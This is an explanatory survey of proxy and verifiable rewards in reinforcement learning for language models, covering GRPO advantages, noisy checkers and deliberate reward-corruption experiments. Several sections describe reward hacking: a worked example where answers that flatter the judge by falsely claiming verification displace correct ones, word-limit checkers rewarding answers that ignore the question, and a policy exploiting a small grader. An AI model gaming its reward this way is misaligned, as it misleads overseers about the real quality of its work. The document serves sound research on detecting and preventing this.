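# Proxy rewards and verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

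## What verifiable and proxy rewards are

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and rely on it heavily for mathematics, programming and multi-step work with tools. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the outcome, for example by running unit tests, which execute code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proxy reward is a score that only tends to track quality, such as a rating by another language model. Both work with the same training procedure, so a developer can swap one for the other and compare the resulting models.

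### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one answer sampled from it. A rollout can be a single line or a long series of file edits and commands. In each training step, the trainer samples several rollouts for each prompt in a batch, and a grader gives every rollout a reward. The optimizer then changes the policy's weights so that rollouts with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards become less probable. The next step samples from the changed policy.

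The training data are therefore the policy's own outputs, which change as it learns. A grader that worked well on early answers may do worse on later ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes one remedy, continually retraining the learned grader on new samples from the policy while mixing in 10% of older data.

"Above average" needs a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own mean. The advantage of rollout i is

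$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r is the reward and std the standard deviation within the group. Every token (word or word fragment) of the rollout gets the same advantage. The full objective multiplies it by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, clips that ratio to a band around 1 to keep steps small, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

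Suppose the policy writes four programs for one problem. Two pass the tests and two fail, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a judge (a language model that grades answers) instead scores the same programs 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is about 0.286.

| Program | Test reward | Advantage | Judge score | Advantage |
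|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.31 |
| B | 1 | +1.00 | 0.6 | +0.26 |
| C | 0 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.09 |
| D | 0 | −1.00 | 0.1 | −1.49 |

The judge's scores change each program's probability in the same direction as the tests do, but by different amounts. They raise the probability of B, which is correct, only about a quarter as much as the tests do, and they barely lower the probability of C, which is wrong. The scores for B and C differ by only 0.1. If the judge had swapped them, training would have made a failing program more likely and a passing one less likely.

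Only score differences within the group affect training. Adding 0.1 to all four judge scores leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does halving them, so a judge that is uniformly too generous does no harm. Four identical scores produce four advantages of zero, whether every program passed or every program failed. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 yield advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a tiny difference that may be pure noise can affect training as much as a large one.

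Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if rewards are pass/fail and k of a prompt's G rollouts pass, the update on that prompt points from the wrong rollouts toward the right ones and scales with the group's standard deviation, √(k(G−k))/G. The update is largest when half the rollouts pass and zero when all pass or all fail. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that with a success rate of p, a passing rollout has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), so rarer successes get more weight. If one of eight rollouts passes, it receives an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures receives −0.38.

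### What counts as verifiable

The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models. Its recipe replaces the learned grader with a verification function that gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training set had about 30,000 prompts. For school mathematics, the function extracted the final number and compared it with the known answer. For instruction following, separate small programs checked whether a response obeyed a constraint in the prompt. Mroueh adds code execution as another type of verification, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists proof checkers, database lookups and game results.

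Researchers differ on which borderline cases count as verifiable. Mroueh's "correctness verification" also includes a language model that judges whether a response is correct when no reference answer exists, and some researchers call any score verifiable if a simple program computes it. It is more useful to distinguish checking an outcome from estimating quality. A program that counts the words two texts share gives the same result every time, but that count is still an estimate of quality.

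A unit test is an incomplete measure of correctness because it covers only the inputs that someone thought to include. *Tulu 3* reports results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, and on HumanEval+, the same problems with many more tests. Within ten attempts, the final 8-billion-parameter model solved 83.9% of the problems by the original tests and 79.2% by the larger set, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 92.4% and 88.0%. Some programs that passed the original tests were therefore wrong. Constraint checkers leave out even more, since a word-limit checker gives full reward to a short answer that ignores the question. Policies can learn to exploit such gaps, so even a run with a verifiable reward needs a separate check.

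### Why developers replace a verifiable reward

The simplest reason is that the check may not exist or may take a lot of work to create. Someone has to write the tests or collect the reference answers, and Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that each benchmark tends to need its own reward function.

Pass/fail rewards are also sparse. A group in which every rollout fails provides no training signal, and most groups on hard problems are like this. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates on 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would either all pass or all fail. *DAPO* (2025) describes a common workaround, which is to discard prompts whose rollouts all pass or all fail and keep sampling, but this takes more computation. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025),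 collecting at least one pass and one failure takes 1/(p(1−p)) − 1 samples on average, where p is the policy's success rate. That is about 10 samples when p is 10% and about 100 when p is 1%. A judge that awards partial credit can score failed rollouts differently, but this helps only if the scores reflect real differences in quality.

For many tasks, though, correctness can't be checked. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of medical consultation and creative writing, where several good answers exist and their quality is partly a matter of judgment. For these tasks, a proxy is the only reward available.

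### The main kinds of proxy

**Reward models.** A reward model is a language model with its output layer changed so that it returns a single number. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to train one, from pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person preferred one answer to the other. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability that the first answer wins, σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ is the sigmoid function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) writes it out, the loss over a dataset of winners w and losers l is

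$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l)\big)\right]$$

If the winner scores one point higher, the model assigns it a 73% chance of winning and the loss is 0.31. If the loser scores one point higher, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, so absolute scores can't be compared across prompts. GRPO discards the absolute level anyway, and *DeepSeekMath* cites this match with how reward models are trained as an argument for the method. GRPO's first use, in that paper, was with a proxy reward model trained on answers that a rule had already marked right or wrong.

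Training a reward model takes many comparisons, and the model learns the habits of the people who made them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length and formatting among the surface features that reward models tend to overfit.

**Judges.** A developer can instead prompt an existing language model to grade the answer. In the simplest version that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10, and the trainer rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. In another version, the judge also sees a reference answer and grades partly by comparing the two.

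**Rubrics.** A rubric splits the judgment into a list of criteria written for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion j as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. With one criterion of each sort, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses negative weights for undesirable properties and adds their absolute value when the property is absent, which is equivalent to giving a positive weight to avoiding a pitfall. A verifiable reward fits this formula as a rubric with a single criterion checked by a program. When a model judges the criteria instead, the score is calculated just as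 exactly, but it depends on the model's judgments.

**Word overlap.** BLEU, an old metric from machine translation, scores an answer by how closely its wording matches a reference text. It takes the shares of the answer's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and multiplies their geometric mean by a penalty if the answer is shorter than the reference. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU with five references agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Training with BLEU as the reward raised the Qwen2.5-7B model's average score on four instruction-following benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with the reward model raised it to 45.9, and training with random rewards raised it to only 35.3.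 BLEU works less well for mathematics, probably because equal expressions can be written in quite different ways.

**Probability of a reference answer.** After the policy writes out its reasoning, the trainer can use the probability it assigns to the known answer as the reward, without a separate grader. For an answer of one or two tokens, this is close to a verifiable reward, because the probability equals the average pass/fail reward that the policy would earn by exact match if it answered many times after the same reasoning. The probability is much less useful for long answers. A reference of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. *RLPR* (2025) instead averages the token probabilities, which also makes the reward less sensitive to synonyms, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues take the logarithm of the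 total. On two mathematics datasets, training with the logarithm matched or slightly beat training with the pass/fail reward in success rate. On long answers, it did no better than ordinary supervised training on the references, and the policy's written reasoning shrank to very little.

Rewarding the probability of the policy's own response is different and riskier. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added such a bonus to a constraint checker, using a fixed reference model to compute the probability. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, as intended, but response quality on a separate score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and much of the text was repetitive because repetition is easy to predict.

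### When a proxy stands in

A proxy *stands in* for a verifiable reward if a policy trained on the proxy does as well as one trained on the verifiable reward, when both are scored by something other than the proxy. The cleanest way to test this is to train two policies from the same model on the same prompts, changing only the reward, and then grade both on new problems with a trustworthy checker.

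The outside measure is essential because almost any reward rises when a policy trains on it. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared several word-overlap metrics as rewards and found that training on a metric gave the best result on that metric, usually with worse results on the others. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

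The comparison should also include the starting model's score, since two runs that learned nothing would tie. Even if a proxy and a verifiable reward produce the same improvement on one model family, the tie may be partly due to the model. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math models' performance in mathematics, apparently by drawing out strategies the models already had, but did not improve Llama and OLMo models in the same way.

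Researchers cannot run this test on tasks without a verifiable reward, because they have no run to compare against. Instead, they check the results with a second grader. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge during training, then graded the finished policies with a larger model and a different prompt. A gain under the second grader is evidence that the policy learned more than the quirks of its training judge. This evidence is weaker than a passed test, because two language models can both give high scores to the same wrong answer.

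## What theory says a substitute score must get right

Any substitute score contains errors. Some errors slow training, while others push it in the wrong direction. Which happens depends less on the error rate than on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors.

### Random errors

The simplest case is a pass/fail checker that errs by chance. It accepts correct answers at the true positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at the false positive rate (FPR), whatever else the answers contain. A correct answer then earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. With a perfect checker the gap between them is 1. With a noisy one it shrinks to

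$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

where FNR is the false negative rate. Statisticians call J Youden's index. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, note that the training signal shrinks by exactly this factor only if the trainer subtracts the group mean without also dividing by the standard deviation.

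GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards makes noise more harmful on hard prompts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For the checker with a J of 0.7, this difference falls from 2.00 to 1.41, or 70% of its noise-free value, on a prompt that the policy solves half the time. On a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, it falls from 3.33 to 1.58, or 47%, because the checker accepts twice as many wrong answers as correct ones, which widens the spread of rewards.

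Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for the share w of wrong answers to a prompt. With one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, it is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Only J can be negative, so its sign sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

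They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems while flipping the test outcomes at chosen rates. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems, without flipping any outcomes. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of those 594 problems.

| FPR | FNR | J | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
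| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose with J, and the model lost nearly all of its ability when J was only slightly below zero. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy, but on a fixed budget, slower training produces a worse model. In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, which the J/σ formula may explain. On a prompt with a 12.8% success rate, it gives a difference in advantage of 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives.

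The prediction that noise affects only speed depends on several assumptions. One is that training includes no penalty for drifting from a reference model. With such a penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the reward but not the penalty, so noise also lowers the final accuracy. The derivation also assumes small steps and a policy that already gives some correct answers. It treats each prompt separately, although in practice an update on one prompt changes the answers to others.

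### Errors that hit a whole group

Checker errors often cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts for the same prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyze the extreme case, in which a checker reverses every reward in a group with probability p.

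A reversal replaces each reward r with 1 − r. The group mean m becomes 1 − m, so each reward's distance from the mean changes from r − m to (1 − r) − (1 − m), which is −(r − m). The standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage A therefore becomes −A, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

The average signal keeps 80% of its strength when p is 0.1, 40% when p is 0.3, and none when p is 0.5. When p is below 0.5, the average update still points in the right direction. This fits Plesner and colleagues' finding that one model lost only about two points on programming problems when p was 0.3.

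Flipping each answer's reward independently with the same probability shrinks all expected reward gaps between answers by the same factor, but it can distort comparisons within a group. Suppose two of four programs are correct and pass, giving advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the checker wrongly fails one of the correct programs, the advantages become +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and training treats that program like the two wrong ones.

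The two error rates can also differ. Suppose that for each group the checker decides with probability a whether to fail all the correct answers, and separately with probability b whether to pass all the wrong ones. There are three possible outcomes:

| What the checker does | Effect on the group | Probability | Example with a = 0.3, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes neither error | Comparisons kept | (1−a)(1−b) | 63% |
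| Makes both errors | Comparisons reversed | ab | 3% |
| Makes exactly one | Comparisons erased, since all rewards are equal | a + b − 2ab | 34% |

The expected advantage is (1 − a − b)A, so J is again the scaling factor. In the example, J is 0.6, the same as for a checker that reverses whole groups 20% of the time. But that checker reverses 20% of comparisons and keeps the rest, while this one reverses only 3% and erases a third. Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities, so an experiment with this kind of noise cannot show whether false positives or false negatives are worse.

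These results hold for the advantages, but the update can differ. GRPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a reversed group does not produce the exact opposite of the correct update. Plesner and colleagues also added no errors to one reward, a penalty for answers without a code block, so it still provided a signal even when p was 0.5. Finally, they redrew the errors each time a prompt came up, whereas a wrong answer key repeats the same error every time, so the error never averages out.

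### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic errors, which depend on the prompt and the answer. A policy can learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones. For example, if a judge accepts any answer that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to use that word, which raises the judge's error rate during training.

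Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. At the start, 30% of its answers are correct, 69% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but flattering to the judge, perhaps because they confidently claim to have checked the result. The judge scores the correct answers 0.9, the plainly wrong ones 0.1 and the flattering ones 1.0. Let each share grow in proportion to exp(score × t), where t is the amount of training. This rule follows from an update that Rad and colleagues describe, in which each step multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of its advantage times the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Accuracy after training for t is

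$$\frac{1}{1 + 2.3\,e^{-0.8t} + \tfrac{1}{30}\,e^{0.1t}}$$

| t | Correct | Plainly wrong | Flattering | Mean judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 79.8% | 16.6% | 3.6% | 0.77 |
| 7 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 80.2% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 0.92 |
| 34 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.95 |
| 60 | 6.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 0.99 |

Accuracy peaks at about 93% near t = 7, falls to 50% near t = 34 and then approaches zero, while the judge's mean score rises throughout. Accuracy rises at first because plainly wrong answers, which score far lower than correct ones, soon disappear. Flattering answers then replace correct ones because they score 0.1 higher. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite two earlier studies in which the true reward similarly rose along with the proxy and then collapsed.

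Accuracy rises as long as correct answers score higher than the average wrong answer, which is the same condition as a positive J. Here, though, the gap shrinks as the policy changes and eventually becomes negative. The average wrong answer scores 0.11 at the start and 0.9 by t = 7, when most of the remaining wrong answers are flattering.

Testing the judge before training would miss the problem. With a pass mark of 0.5, the judge is right about 99% of the starting answers. A test set of 200 answers would contain about two flattering ones, and 13% of such sets would contain none. Even a precise measurement of the judge's accuracy would not show how training will turn out. If the judge gave flattering answers 0.85 instead of 1.0, it would still be 99% accurate at the same pass mark, but the policy's accuracy would climb toward 100%. If flattering answers kept their score of 1.0 but were a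 hundred times rarer, the judge would be 99.99% accurate, and the policy's accuracy would still fall to 50%, near t = 80. The outcome depends on the highest-scoring answer the policy can reach, and an average over the starting answers gives a rare answer almost no weight. In controlled runs, Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the initial false positive rate was very low.

The form of the reward also affects accuracy. If the trainer converted scores to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5, correct and flattering answers would earn the same reward and stay at a ratio of 30 to 1. Accuracy would level off at about 97% instead of collapsing.

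A penalty for drifting from the starting policy can also prevent the collapse. If the trainer maximizes the expected score minus β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another), the best policy is the one in the table at t = 1/β. A β of about 0.14 would keep that policy at its peak accuracy, but finding this value requires an independent measure of accuracy. Mroueh proves that GRPO with pass/fail rewards and such a penalty has a similar solution, which multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exponential weights.

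Real training is less orderly than this example. At the start, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a flattering answer, and a policy may never sample a much rarer kind of answer. The same weights also produce the answers to different prompts, so a trick learned on one prompt can spread to others.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues looked for proxies that are safe to optimize whatever path training takes. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, it gives a higher expected score to the one with the lower true reward. They prove that if all randomized policies are possible, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, except in trivial cases where one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally.

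This is a much stricter requirement than ranking answers correctly. Suppose a judge scores two correct programs 0.9 and 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1. A policy that always writes the second correct program is always right and scores 0.6. A policy that writes the first correct program 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time is right less often but averages 0.82. For a single prompt with a pass/fail true reward, the only unhackable judge that distinguishes between answers at all is one that gives every correct answer the same score and every wrong answer the same lower score.

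The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. With a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. If the robot must either clean or skip each room, without randomizing, rewarding it for only two of the rooms is safe. Rewarding it for only one is unsafe because cleaning that room alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two. Language models sample their answers at random, so the stricter result is the relevant one for them.

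The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee against hacking, but it does not show that hacking will happen. A proxy counts as hackable even if the loss of true reward is tiny or training would never move from the better policy to the worse one. The proof also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

### Agreement on the starting policy's answers

In the worst case, optimizing a substitute score with a low average error can produce a policy that is always wrong. Suppose correct answers deserve a score of 1 and wrong ones 0, and a judge is exact except on one kind of wrong answer, which it scores 1.1. If that kind makes up a share ε of the test data, the average error is only 1.1ε. But a policy that fully optimizes the score will give that kind of answer every time. Its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward, is 1 however small ε is.

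Theory can guarantee low regret only if the average error is small compared with the share of the rarest answer. If the average error is δ and every possible answer has a share of at least s, the error on any single answer is at most δ/s and the regret is at most 2δ/s. For text, s is tiny. If it were 0.00003, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.0000015. This is a worst case, since real training may stop long before it finds a rare answer with a large error.

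*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accounts for how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a starting policy, and reward hacking as optimizing the proxy until the true reward falls below its starting level. In one example, a traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy that optimized speed had its cars block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

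Their main theorem sets a floor under the change in true reward:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here Δ is the change from the starting policy. Under the starting policy, σ is the standard deviation and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The χ² divergence is large if the new policy often gives answers that the starting policy rarely gave.

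In the three-answer example, the correlation r is 0.97 at the start. At t = 7, χ² is 2.3 and the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 83%, compared with the actual 93%. At t = 34, χ² is 25 and the guarantee is just under 50%. At t = 60, χ² is 86 and the guarantee is only 7%, which is below the starting accuracy of 30%. A correlation of 0.97 therefore gives a useful guarantee only while the policy stays close to where it began.

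Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties on drift while training a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best χ² penalty to 16.94. They found that a policy could hack the larger model too, so it was an imperfect standard.

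To apply the theorem, a developer needs true rewards for a sample of the starting policy's answers, and these may not be available. The floor also drops quickly for long answers, because small changes to each token multiply. If 100 independent tokens each have a χ² of 0.05, the whole answer has a χ² of about 130. Even with an r of 0.97, the proxy would have to rise by more than 2.7 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

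### Accurate scores that are too close together

A proxy can also rank answers perfectly and still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's answers, raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can therefore be arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce, and a much less accurate one can be faster.

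Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be poor for another. Variance matters only for training. In best-of-N selection, which samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the Pythia-2.8B model using a strong reward model in place of the true reward. They made a second version of this reward that kept every ranking but compressed the scores, reducing the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. They also trained five proxies, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. The compressed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one proxy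 even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner when the policy was trained on a proxy, and sometimes fell.

A pass/fail reward also has little variance on prompts that the policy rarely solves, which is another reason accurate partial credit can speed up training. GRPO offsets part of the problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but this also magnifies scoring noise. The theorem on minimum time covers ordinary language models, but the proofs that one reward model beats another apply to a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. All the proofs use exact gradients, which real training only estimates from samples. Razin and colleagues report that the practical implications also held in ordinary training, including runs with GRPO.

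High variance does not guarantee success either. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

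## Experiments that corrupt a verifiable reward on purpose

A researcher with a reliable checker can deliberately corrupt its rewards, train a policy on them, and grade the policy with the original checker. Because the researcher chooses the errors, they know the exact rate and form, which is rarely possible with a real judge. The form of the errors matters at least as much as their rate.

### Scattered errors in unit tests

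Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three unit tests each. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation, and sampled 16 programs per problem. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed, and a response without a code block scored −0.25. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed all the test results for its 16 programs with a fixed probability. They scored the models with the real tests and averaged two evaluations from late in training. Before this training, the model scored 0.487.

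| Groups reversed | Runs | Late score | Change from clean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
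| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average loss stays within one point at noise levels up to 20% and reaches two points at 30%. The intervals include losses of about three points at 20% noise, and they cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. Comparing each run's best score instead gives losses of 1.7 points at 25% noise and 2.1 at 30%, with intervals that exclude zero. At 50% noise, the final scores of the four runs differed so much that the interval is of little use.

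Reversing 40% of groups made the policy less reliable but did not reduce the number of problems it could solve within 16 attempts. Its best success rate on a single attempt was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for clean training. Within 16 attempts, both policies solved 89.4% of the problems.

Reversing a whole group is a mild error because the average update keeps its direction, as shown earlier in the algebra of flipped groups. Plesner and colleagues compared it with three other error patterns at a rate of 10%. The table gives the best validation scores for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B.

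| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for every program in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected individual programs distorted the comparisons within a group and lowered performance by three to five points, while errors shared across the group lowered it by about one. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

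Part of the apparent tolerance of noise may come from the task. The untrained model often ran out of tokens before finishing its answer, and the penalty for a missing code block, which the noise did not affect, trained it to finish. In a separate sweep, the false positive and false negative rates were both 50%, so every program with a code block had the same expected reward. The policy still peaked at 0.781. If that result, which comes from a single random seed, is typical, about 70% of the improvement from 0.487 to 0.900 required no information about correctness, and noise could reduce only the rest.

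### Model graders in place of the tests

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869, close to the clean runs' 0.900 and 0.884. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps, then fell to 0.652 by the end while the grader's reward kept rising.

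Both graders recognized more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. Policies trained with the 4B grader reached an average peak of 0.704, compared with 0.817 for policies trained with 40% of groups reversed at random. A grader's mistakes can therefore do more harm than a large amount of random noise.

The rising reward and falling score are consistent with reward hacking but do not prove it. The grader scored training problems, while the real tests scored validation problems, and nobody identified a trick that the policy had learned. Each grader also had only one run and judged a different policy's programs, so the smaller grader's lower precision could partly result from its policy writing fewer correct programs.

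### Random and wrong rewards in mathematics

In mathematics, some models improved even when the reward contained no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards. All the runs used the same dataset, but the one that rewarded wrong answers used only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

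| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the spurious rewards or became worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the benefit mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data were collected. On that test, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

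Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behavior learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

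Random rewards can reinforce a habit even though they give every answer an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far each token's probability can move in one step. A 20% limit lets a token at 50% rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many steps, this could favor whatever the model already tends to write. In their runs without clipping, accuracy did not improve consistently.

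Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. When they trained the same model with coin flips as rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large. Accuracy often rose without clipping, and some runs with clipping lost accuracy. They also found gains outside the Qwen family. A Llama model already trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before its updates became unstable around step 150.

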